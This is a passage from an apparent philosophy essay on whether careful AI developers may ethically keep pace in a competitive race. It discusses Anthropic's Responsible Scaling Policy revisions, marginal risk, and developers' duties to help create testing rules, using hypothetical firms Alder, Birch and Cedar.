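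George's case gives an engineer a good reason to turn down a job at Alder, even if a more reckless engineer would take it. But it gives the patients no reason to complain if she accepts and makes the model safer. Integrity is therefore a better objection to the claim that careful people ought to join the race than to the claim that they are permitted to join.

Complicity is a separate worry. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that almost no single crew affected the outcome. Kutz holds that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much difference they make. On this view, a tester who signs off Alder's release shares responsibility for it even if a colleague would have signed instead. The view applies less well to rival companies, because Alder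 and Birch are not carrying out a joint plan, and each would be glad if the other stopped.

A harder objection comes from the duty not to harm. Most people think it wrong to kill one person to stop somebody else from killing two, and the replacement argument seems to permit something similar, since Alder endangers patients so that Birch will not endanger more of them. The objection is strong if the two developers would endanger different patients. If Alder's model puts patients in Ohio at risk and Birch's would have threatened patients in Texas, the Ohio patients can object that they are being endangered to protect others. The objection is much weaker if the same patients face a smaller risk with Alder in the race than without it, because each of them then has a reason to want Alder there. The argument can therefore succeed in principle, but only if the developer's participation lowers the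 overall risk to the people it endangers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's founders based their company on this argument. Amodei writes that they expected the world to face less risk from AI with a careful developer than if the company did not exist. The argument can also change what a developer is willing to promise, as shown by the history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

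In the first version, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to meet the safety standards for them. It might loosen these restrictions only if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

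The second version, of October 2024, had a broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The main promise remained, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

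Anthropic gave up that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and gives the replacement argument as its reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

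The gap between the two lists is widest for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even a top-tier state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, systematically test its models' behavior, and write reports that outsiders can review. These measures are substantial, but the company could carry out all of them and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

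Critics call this a broken promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision if competitors did not make similar commitments, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had made a binding commitment. He also thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

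Karnofsky is right that the earlier versions contained exits, but Anthropic changed the policy before it needed one. In the new policy, it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" and says only that it looks likely enough to prepare for. Hobbes would not accept that as a new cause for fear, since Anthropic knew in 2023 that its rivals might be less careful. Anthropic could answer that it made its promise to the public and not to its rivals, and that it had hoped governments would act sooner. It also announced the change instead of quietly ignoring the old rule. Still, employees and customers who relied on the promise to pause have a fair complaint, because a promise gives them little protection if it lapses when keeping it looks likely to hurt the company.

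The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gave the rewrite a mixed review, which seems fair. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and explain why it believes the benefits justify them. That gives outsiders more to criticize, but they can no longer point to a clear rule requiring the company to stop.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate, which it says was already true. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.4 followed in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

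### What developers promise about their rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

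If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make strong arguments for safety, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will again delay if it has to.

If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. In this case it doesn't promise to delay.

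None of these promises requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation developers usually complain about. Suppose Alder, Birch and a third firm, Cedar, are level, Birch is careless, and Alder and Cedar have both adopted Anthropic's appendix. Neither Alder nor Cedar has to delay, because neither is in the lead and not every competitor is careful. Birch's carelessness frees them both from having to delay, even though they could have trusted each other.

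The promises to delay also apply only when the evidence about competitors is "clear" or "strong", and Anthropic accepts that it will often lack such evidence. A developer that knows little about its rivals is therefore free to continue. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, though it does not promise to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

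The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities advance, or are expected to advance, at twice the previous rate, and AI doing the research is plausibly a major reason. If a normal year brought the equivalent of a 9-fold increase in scale, doubled progress would mean roughly an 81-fold increase. In July, Anthropic specified that constant or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, but the change also makes the promises harder to trigger.

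These promises may soon matter. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, in a document published the day before the filing, Anthropic said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns a trend rather than a single model.

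METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. It calculated from unpublished figures that progress had sped up 1.97 times, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold. If Anthropic does soon have a model past the threshold, whether it must delay will depend mostly on what it knows about its rivals. With OpenAI so close, Anthropic could hardly show that no competitor will soon have one too.

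Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default. It may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. The company recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them itself may depend on whether others do.

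As written, OpenAI's clause is the best of the three, because the company has to show that a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. Under Anthropic's appendix, the company has a duty to delay only if there is good evidence about its rivals. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met its conditions, so the difference in wording would matter little if the company were determined to release.

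### When everyone adds only a little

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already cause. A developer might admit that AI systems like its own are dangerous and still say that its latest model adds little danger, because criminals could use another company's instead.

Suppose criminals cannot carry out a certain attack without AI. With one suitable model on the market, there is a 10% chance of an attack each year. A second model raises it to 11%, because some criminals who cannot get past one company's safeguards will get past the other's, and a third raises it to 11.5%. Alder, Birch and Cedar each sell such a model. Each can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model alone would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point. But if all three withdrew their models, the risk would fall by 11.5 points, which is 10 points more than the three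 reported reductions combined.

Glover told a story with the same structure. A hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Some of the bandits later feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit can say that he harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to a whole lunch.

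A bandit who stays at home saves a hundred beans, but Alder may prevent almost no attacks by withdrawing alone. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. That principle explains what is wrong with the three developers' reports. It doesn't prove that Alder must withdraw while the others continue, since it would be hard to demand a sacrifice that protects nobody. But it does mean that Alder is responsible for more than the half-point.

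Marginal comparisons can also allow risk to build up over time. Suppose Alder and Birch keep releasing models in response to each other, and each new model adds one percentage point to the risk from those already on sale. After ten releases, the risk is ten points higher, although each release was only slightly worse than what was already available.

Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If it believes the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit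 Trust must both approve the risk report. These rules make the reasoning visible and give people other than the chief executive a say. But no outsider can veto the decision, and the rules do not limit how far the total risk may rise.

### When holding back is safer

Whether a developer reduces the danger by keeping pace depends on what would happen if it didn't. Suppose that there is a 10% risk of catastrophe if Alder keeps pace. If Alder holds back and a reckless rival leads, the risk is 15%. If Alder holds back and the others slow down too, it is 5%. (These figures are invented.) Let q be the chance that a reckless rival would lead. The risk if Alder holds back is then

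15q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 10q percent.

Holding back carries a risk of less than 10% if q is below one half. At q = 0.4 the risk is 9%, so holding back is safer, but at q = 0.6 it is 11%, so keeping pace is safer. A developer that believes its rivals would race on may therefore have a real argument, but it needs to show that a reckless rival would probably lead, not just that one exists.

The break-even point also depends on the other figures. If a reckless leader would bring the risk to 25%, keeping pace is safer whenever q is above 0.25. If Alder underestimates the danger of its own participation, and keeping pace carries a 14% risk, it is safer only when q is above 0.9.

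The case for keeping pace depends on Alder being a careful developer. Each precaution it drops to keep up, such as the test it skipped, makes keeping pace riskier and weakens the case. A developer that has dropped every precaution its rival has dropped no longer protects anyone from a worse leader. The argument can justify staying in the race with good safeguards, but it is a poor defense of omitting them.

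Alder also has more than two options. It could hold back for a month, announce that it will continue to wait if its rivals slow down, and resume if they don't. Suppose the lost month would raise the risk in that second case from 10% to 11%, because Alder would return with less influence. The risk of this plan is

11q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 6q percent,

which is below 10% as long as q is less than five sixths. Even a developer that thinks its rivals will probably race on should usually prefer to find out, provided that it can catch up again. In a race where one month decides everything, it could not, but developers have already waited longer than that in 2026 without dropping out.

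### Would someone else build it anyway?

The premise that someone will build the technology anyway is strongest for capabilities that already exist. For example, Chinese developers nearly matched the cyberattack skills of Anthropic's Mythos within months of its release. The most advanced systems might otherwise arrive years later, and that time could help people working on defenses or laws.

Leading developers also help others to follow. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, the company removed details that it said "could accelerate other AI developers" (quoted in Zinner). If a few numbers about its progress can speed up rivals, its products and commercial success presumably can too. A developer is therefore partly hastening the future it says it cannot prevent.

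The philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad raise a related objection in the debate about AI systems that might be conscious and suffer. Developers may argue that they should create such systems before less scrupulous people do, and Bradley and Saad object that this reasoning intensifies the race that worries the developers. The objection applies equally to safety. Suppose Alder and Birch each put q at 0.6 because they see the other hurrying. Both keep pace, and the risk is 10%, when it would have been 5% if both had held back. Each predicted the other's behavior correctly, but only because the other was making the same argument.

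This shows that the replacement argument cannot be good advice for all developers at once. It doesn't refute the argument for a single developer, which has to respond to its rivals as they are.

### Would the replacement be worse?

Every developer can say that its rivals are less careful, but if five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. The belief that other developers were less careful also helped lead to the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which added two competitors to the race.

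The argument also depends on which rival would take over. The most likely replacement for a leading developer is the one just behind it, though the leader may be tempted to compare itself with the most reckless company or government it can imagine. If Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI or Google would probably take the lead, and OpenAI canceled a release over safety in October. An authoritarian state might be far worse, as Amodei fears, but the further behind it is, the more time a careful developer can spend on safety before that state could take the lead.

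Some critics doubt that Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, argues that the company has always concentrated on distant catastrophes at the expense of harm from current products. She describes the February rewrite as dropping a "veneer of safety". Her complaint is partly about priorities, and a company could neglect everyday errors while doing better than its rivals on catastrophic risks. But if a developer asks the public to trust it with a dangerous technology because it is more careful, it should expect people to judge its whole record.

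### What influence is worth

Amodei's main evidence of influence is what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He has an obvious interest in the story, but the mechanism is plausible, since companies compete hard for engineers. The Responsible Scaling Policy may be another example. Anthropic hoped that others would draw on it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. But other companies can also follow a leader that weakens its commitments, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause may make such promises look naive to everyone else.

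A developer does not have to be first to have this kind of influence. Amodei accepts that a company behind the leader can still get others to raise their standards, though less powerfully. A developer could therefore stay a few months behind, close enough to attract good researchers and advise legislators, without advancing the frontier. Defenders of racing have to show that the extra influence from being first justifies the faster AI development it causes, and nobody has measured either effect.

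A developer also has to use its influence at some point, because a lead that it always saves for a more important moment never protects anyone. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead is valuable because it commits the company to using a lead for safety, but the promise no longer applies once the lead is gone. A developer that takes its own argument seriously should say in advance what would persuade it that the argument had failed, for example two years in which its rivals copied none of its safeguards, or evidence that its releases had sped up the field by more than its research had made the field safer.

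### The November statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". They also say that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had joined the signers. As Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports, the center, a San Francisco nonprofit, also organized the statement, and it cites the end of the unilateral commitments to pause as one of its grounds. (It also objects to the company's lobbying.)

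The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. They hardly agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and a few of them run other AI companies. But their views are so varied that it is hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that its members disagree about nearly everything else but share a fear of companies that come to believe everyone benefits from their dominance.

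That charge is serious, because a company that wanted power for its own sake would find the replacement argument convenient, but it does not show that the argument is false. The statement describes Anthropic's rivals as racing too, and does not address whether the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped and they continued. Its strongest point is that outsiders, who have to rely heavily on the company's word that it is careful, have less reason to trust that word if the company weakens its commitments and then advertises to investors the research it calls dangerous.

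Anthropic defends itself mainly by comparing itself with other developers. In September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Twelve days later, Amodei published a longer account of why the company stays at the front. He admits to many mistakes but argues that the company's record supports the strategy, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

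Both sides may be right. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The replacement argument depends only on the company being better than the alternatives. Whether the company is safe enough also matters to the people at risk, because in the example above the safer choice at q = 0.6 still leaves them with a 10% risk of catastrophe.

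Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signers, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he is not confident whether it is moral to build such a technology because one would do it more safely than the competition. He is confident that anyone who takes on that task takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". The replacement argument supports this second claim, because a developer that keeps pace only to stop a worse one from taking the lead has to regard the race as a misfortune and has good reason to want it to end.

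## The duty to change soft constraints

A developer with good reason to want the race to end may also have a duty to help end it. Alder finds it hard to take the time for its test because its investors are impatient, Birch is about to release, and no law makes both firms wait. Alder can do little about these soft constraints in two weeks, but it could do a good deal before its next model is ready.

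### Duties to become able

Gilabert calls duties of this kind dynamic. They require people to change their circumstances so that an outcome becomes achievable, or more achievable, whereas ordinary duties require people to bring about an outcome in the circumstances they are in. Alder has an ordinary duty to test its present model. If it must also put itself in a position to test the next model, that duty is dynamic.

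An agent has power over an outcome to the extent that it can voluntarily determine whether the outcome occurs. It has dynamic power to the extent that it can voluntarily determine whether its circumstances change in a way that gives it more or less power over the outcome. In the earlier example, Alder had only a 5% chance of bringing about a joint delay by its own efforts. Suppose that a year of talks, and a way for each firm to check on the other, would raise that chance to 50%. If Alder can start this process, it has considerable dynamic power over a joint delay, although it has very little ordinary power over one today.

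Gilabert's historical example is the labor movement. Workers without the vote could not elect anyone to pass laws limiting their hours or making their workplaces safer. But they could campaign for the vote, and once they had it, they used it to press for those laws.

Dynamic duties can also require people to make themselves less powerful. Gilabert suggests eliminating nuclear arsenals as a possible example. Alder would do something similar if it gave an outside laboratory the right to block its releases.

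### When the best next step closes the road

Gilabert uses a diagram of four points to show why it is important to look ahead. P is the present situation, and R is the best outcome. R can't be reached directly from P, but Q and S can. S is better than Q in itself, but R can be reached from Q and not from S. Someone who considers only the next step will choose S and lose the chance of reaching R.

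In his example, Celeste, the party leader mentioned earlier, can join a less progressive party in an alliance that would win the coming election and pass some reforms. But the other party would dominate the alliance, and deeper reforms would become very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If she instead waits and builds up her own party, she can lead an alliance into the following election and probably achieve much more.

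Alder could face the same kind of choice. Suppose Birch proposes a joint pledge to test every new model for two weeks. Legislators are considering a bill that would make every developer test for three months, but they would drop it if the industry seemed to be solving the problem itself. Signing the pledge is S, refusing it and supporting the bill is Q, and the law is R. Alder will test its own models properly either way. But if it refuses the pledge, Birch will test nothing and the hospitals will have less protection until the law passes.

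Let S be worth 60, Q 40 and R 100, and let r be the chance that Q leads to R. If the bill fails, Birch's offer is gone and things stay as they are at Q. The expected value of choosing Q is then

100r + 40(1 − r) = 40 + 60r,

which is more than 60 once r exceeds one third. If the bill has a 50% chance of passing, Q is worth 70 and Alder should refuse the pledge. If the chance is 20%, Q is worth 52 and Alder should sign.

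This assumes that the law would pass immediately. Suppose instead that it would take three years to pass and that each outcome's value is per year. Over ten years, signing the pledge is worth 600 and refusing it is worth 400 + 420r, so r has to exceed about 48% for refusing to be better. Over five years, signing is worth 300 and refusing is worth 200 + 120r, so the threshold rises to about 83%. A developer that expects the most dangerous years to come soon therefore has more reason to accept the protection it can get now.

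Alder should also check whether S rules out R. The pledge could be written to expire after a year and to state that both firms still support the bill. If that left a 25% chance of the law, S would be worth 70 on the original figures, and Q would be better only if r were above one half. Improving the pledge may do more good than arguing about whether to sign it.

Some versions of the replacement argument have the same structure as choosing Q. A developer that speeds up the race now, to gain influence it could later use to make the whole industry safer, accepts a worse situation for the sake of a better one. That can be reasonable, but the developer needs some evidence about r.

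### Where the duty comes from

The simplest ground for a dynamic duty is that anyone who ought to achieve an end ought to take the available means to it. Someone who has promised to attend a wedding in another city ought to buy a ticket before the train sells out. Alder ought to test any model that might endanger hospitals before releasing it. If Alder can foresee that it will lack the money or resolve when the time comes, it ought to set money aside or sign a contract that commits it to finishing the test.

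If several means would be enough, Alder may choose among them. One is nearly always available, because a developer can withhold a model that it cannot make safe enough to release. So the duty is to make adequate testing possible or stay out of the market. A developer determined to stay in the market has in effect chosen to make testing possible.

The principle may not hold when the agent will not follow through. Professor Procrastinate arguably should not accept a task he will never finish, even though accepting it is a means to finishing it. But most of the steps Alder could take would be reasonable even without follow-through. For example, a cash reserve does the hospitals no harm if the directors later become too afraid to act.

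This ground gives Alder a duty to remove obstacles to meeting its own obligations, but it does not show that Alder must help make Birch's models safe.

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued that people who cannot avoid affecting each other have a duty to leave the "state of nature", a condition without public law, and submit to a common legal order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* contrasts his appeal to everyone's freedom with the arguments of Hobbes and John Locke, which appeal to what each person would gain by leaving. In a state of nature, each person acts on their own judgment of what is right, and everyone else is subject to the results.

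Capps and Rivers (2024) emphasize in *The Postulate of Public Right* that Kant considered this a perfect duty, which people owe to each other and may force each other to fulfil. It is therefore much stricter than a duty of charity, which leaves people some freedom to choose when and how much to give. Kant held that people who fight in a state of nature may do each other no injustice, because each claims the same liberty, but that they do a very great wrong by wanting to remain in it. Similarly, Alder and Birch may have no complaint against each other for racing, but both may still be wrong to want the race to continue without rules.

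Part of Kant's argument applies well to developers. Where no law sets a standard, each developer decides for itself how much danger the hospitals must bear. Alder may decide more carefully than Birch, but the hospitals are still subject to a private company's judgment, and only a public rule can change that. However, the two firms are hardly in a state of nature, since they are already subject to a legislature and courts and lack a rule on only one subject. Alder also has no right to force Birch to test, though a legislature does. For a private company, Kant's duty therefore amounts mainly to accepting public rules, helping legislators write good ones, and not obstructing them.

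In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions, and to help establish just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when this is not too burdensome. He called the duty natural because people have it whether or not they have promised anything. He was writing about individuals, so the duty fits Alder's engineers and directors, as citizens, better than it fits Alder. It gives an engineer a reason to sign a petition for better rules. But a company could use the exception for burdensome actions every year, since it would always be under some pressure.

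The argument from means to ends suits a private company best because it starts from duties the company already has. It does not depend on whether a company is enough like a citizen to have Rawls's duty or Kant's. Kant's argument still helps explain why a developer should want public rules even if it trusts its own judgment.

### Did the ability exist all along?

Wiens objects to dynamic duties on the ground mentioned earlier, that an outcome is already feasible if some long route leads to it. If he is right, such a duty has nothing left to make feasible.

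Gilabert replies that the difference is only one of terminology. People can describe the same facts as developing a new ability or as already being able to reach an end by taking certain means. Either way, someone who ought to speak a new language by next summer has to start learning it now.

Gilabert seems right, but developers' case would be no stronger if he were wrong. If universal testing was achievable all along through a long process, developers cannot say that it was infeasible, and they should have started earlier.

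The idea of a dynamic duty also helps identify when a developer failed. Suppose no testing law could have taken effect before next year. If Alder made no effort in January to bring one about, it was already at fault then. If Alder did what it could and the legislature voted the bill down, Alder met its dynamic duty.

### Can anyone see far enough ahead?

Wiens has a more serious objection. He thinks humans lack the cognitive capacity to work out whether a long-range goal is feasible, because too many factors interact and early choices can permanently close off later ones.

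Aiming for something close to the ideal is also risky. Wiens points out that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 warning about correcting only some of a market's defects applies to political ideals too. A law that made every developer except Birch test for three months would look very similar to R, but it might send customers to the one company that tests nothing and leave the hospitals worse off than they would be with no law.

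Wiens prefers to start from known failures rather than ideals. He thinks reformers should identify a situation that is worse than some feasible alternative, find its causes, compare remedies, and choose one that, as far as anyone can tell, leaves room for later improvement. He admits that this approach could leave them stuck with a mediocre result, but thinks people who aim at distant ideals run the same risk because they can't see any further ahead.

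Silva agrees that nobody can assess goals that are centuries away, but thinks goals a few decades away can be manageable. He points out that Wiens never says how long the long term is. His main example is "sunrise" legislation, which takes effect many years after legislators pass it. The delay makes a reform more acceptable to people who would fight it if it applied immediately. For instance, the French government decided in 2017 to ban the sale of petrol and diesel cars by 2040. An immediate ban would very probably have failed. Silva adds that sunrise laws work best where they are hard to repeal.

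A sunrise rule might suit a race in which the lead changes hands. Alder and Birch would each resist losing a lead to a rule that started today, but if the rule started in two years, neither would know which of them it would hurt more. However, the hospitals would have to wait two years for protection, and if the technology changes quickly, the rule may be outdated by then.

Wiens's objection is weaker against modest reforms. He accepts that people may be able to assess limited changes over the short to medium term, and requiring developers to test models before release is a limited change. His own method also leads to this requirement, because releasing untested models is a known failure with fairly clear causes. The objection is much stronger against a developer that defends racing today by describing the society it will help to build in 30 years.

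### Does the duty have a limit?

There will always be another constraint to work on. Alder could hold one more meeting with Birch or brief one more senator, so fulfilling the duty might seem to require all of the company's time and effort.

But a dynamic duty can be outweighed, and its strength depends on what an effort is likely to achieve and what other work it displaces. Suppose a testing law would be worth $4 billion to the public. If Alder's first $10 million of effort raises the chance of the law from zero to 10%, the expected benefit is $400 million. If another $50 million would raise the chance only from 30% to 31%, the expected benefit is $40 million, which is less than the effort would cost. Alder can reasonably decline to spend that $50 million, particularly if it would pay for more testing instead.

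In practice nobody knows these figures well, so the upper limit is vague. It is much easier to recognize a developer that has done too little, such as one that has never made a proposal to its rivals or that pays lobbyists to defeat testing laws.

The limit on required sacrifice is also higher for a developer than for a bystander. Alder needs better conditions so that it can stop endangering people, and one must sacrifice more for that than to help strangers. A charity that campaigns for hospital security may give up when the work becomes too expensive, but if Alder gives up, it still has to decide what to do with a model it cannot adequately test.

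### Should companies shape the rules?

A duty to change institutions seems to give AI companies a reason to seek more political influence, and many people would prefer that they had less. Gilabert mentions Rawls's concern about the "curse of money" in politics, which makes it very hard for poorer citizens to promote reforms. A developer that spends $100 million campaigning for a good law is still using an advantage that the patients do not have.

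Alder can fulfill much of this duty without engaging in politics. It can build a reserve, negotiate better contracts, warn its investors that it will sometimes delay, and talk to Birch. It can also stop opposing useful laws, which reduces its political influence.

When Alder cannot avoid politics, it can publicly tell legislators what they need to know about its models, so that critics can check what it says. This is better than private meetings or campaign donations, which add to Alder's influence without making anyone better informed. People should be cautious when a leading developer supports a rule, because a three-month test that only delays Alder could bankrupt a small competitor. Alder's motives would be easier to trust if it supported helping small firms pay for testing.

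The objection therefore limits how a company may pursue reform, but it does not show that the company should do nothing. If a developer stayed completely silent about the danger, legislators would have to learn about it from an accident.

### Does it let developers postpone what they owe?

Developers are most likely to misuse the idea of a dynamic duty by saying they are working toward industry-wide standards while they release untested models. The claim sounds responsible, and a company can repeat it for years.

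The misuse comes from treating the dynamic duty as a replacement for the ordinary one. For example, a landlord who campaigns for stricter fire codes must still put smoke alarms in his own building.

The temptation is greater when the present duty really has lapsed because Alder cannot fulfil it. Alder should then be able to say what it will change by the next release, who is in charge of the change, and what it will do if the attempt fails. Without dates, nobody can tell whether a company is slowly improving its position or has only announced that it will.

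### Choosing between paths

Gilabert is unsure whether any mechanical procedure could settle which path to take, but he offers four guidelines. One is to use decision theory to compare the expected value of the paths, as in the choice between the pledge and the bill, while also counting the moral costs and dangers of each. For example, Q might be permanent, or it might lead to T, a catastrophe.

Suppose that refusing the pledge has a 50% chance of leading to the law and a 40% chance of leaving things at Q. There is also a 10% chance that Birch, with no pledge to restrain it, releases a model that shuts down hospitals across a whole region. If that outcome is worth −200, refusing is worth

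0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.1 × (−200) = 46,

and Alder should sign. With the chance of the law fixed at 50%, refusing the pledge is better only if the chance of the catastrophe is below about 4%.

When nobody can estimate the probabilities, Gilabert suggests choosing by the stakes. When the stakes are extremely high, it may be right to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means signing the pledge. When they are low, people can reasonably pick the option with the best possible outcome.

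Rights matter as well as expected value. Gilabert warns that accepting a setback now for greater progress later is sometimes unacceptable, because it sacrifices some people's rights for the future benefit of others, or even of the same people. Alder may refuse the pledge and keep testing its own models, but it must not release a dangerous model in the hope that the resulting accident will persuade legislators to act.

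He also advises treating ignorance as a soft constraint that people may have a duty to reduce. Suppose Alder thinks the bill's chance of passing is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. If there is no danger of a catastrophe, refusing the pledge is worth 64 on average, slightly more than the 60 from signing. But if Alder can first find out which figure is right, it will sign in one case and refuse in the other, for an average of 68. Spending a few weeks asking legislators how they intend to vote would therefore be worthwhile, provided Birch's offer stays open.

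Another guideline concerns timing. Reformers can appeal to what people already believe, which is more persuasive but may lead only to shallow changes, or argue for new principles, which fewer people will accept. Gilabert thinks a crisis makes people more receptive to both approaches, because existing arrangements are visibly failing them. In an ordinary year, Alder might do best to tell Birch that an accident would expose it to lawsuits. After an attack on a hospital, Birch may also listen to an argument about patients' rights. Frightened legislators can quickly pass bad laws as well as good ones, so Alder should help work out a sensible rule before a crisis.

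Gilabert's last guideline is to give the people affected a fair part in the decision. Sometimes every option involves a loss, and he thinks such choices are less troubling if those who will live with the consequences make them. Alder faces such a choice about the pledge, since it would be giving up some of the hospitals' protection now for a chance of better protection later. It should therefore ask the hospitals which they prefer. They may know that their old software will be gone in two years, or that they could not survive another six months without help.

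### Who owes how much

A testing law, or a shared laboratory that tests every developer's models, would need work and money from many people. How much each of them owes depends, among other things, on how much power they have to bring about the change, how much they contributed to the problem, and how much they benefit from it.

Suppose a shared laboratory would cost $60 million. Alder, Birch and Cedar, the developer that always tests, agree on these percentages for their shares of each:

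| | Power to help | Contribution to the race | Benefit from the race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Birch | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Cedar | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If the three considerations count equally, Alder and Birch each owe $24 million and Cedar owes $12 million. But Cedar could object that it owes this much mainly because it can pay. If only contribution and benefit counted, its share would fall to 10%, or $6 million.

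Cedar's objection seems fair for money, which anyone can hand over, but power matters more for tasks that only some people can do. If Cedar has the only engineers who know how to build the laboratory, Cedar should build it, however little it did to cause the race, and the other two should pay most of the cost. If they refuse, Cedar may have to cover their share and claim the money from them afterward.

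Some kinds of agent also have far more power than others. Legislators, like the senator in Silva's example, can advance a testing law just by voting for it, so they have a large share of the duty to create one even if they did nothing to start the race. This does not reduce the duty developers have because they contributed to the race. A developer that persuaded legislators to drop an earlier bill has a particular duty to correct what it told them, because it helped create the constraint.

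At Alder, the directors have the greatest duty to change soft constraints because they can change contracts and company policy. The tester who joined in March can report what she finds and perhaps sign a petition. If she is promoted to the board, her duty will grow, even though she will be no more to blame for the race than before.

### What remains due in the meantime

Alder will release models before reform is complete. Until then, it must still take the precautions it can, since a constraint that prevents the best precaution rarely prevents all of them. If Alder cannot finish a three-month test, for example, it can block the model's most dangerous functions, limit who may use the model, and watch for attacks.

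Alder must also disclose the remaining risk. It should tell the hospitals which tests it did not finish and what the early trials found, so that they can disconnect their most vulnerable systems or bring in extra security staff. It can do this without publishing instructions for an attack. Disclosure also helps reform, because legislators are unlikely to fix a problem that every company describes as under control.

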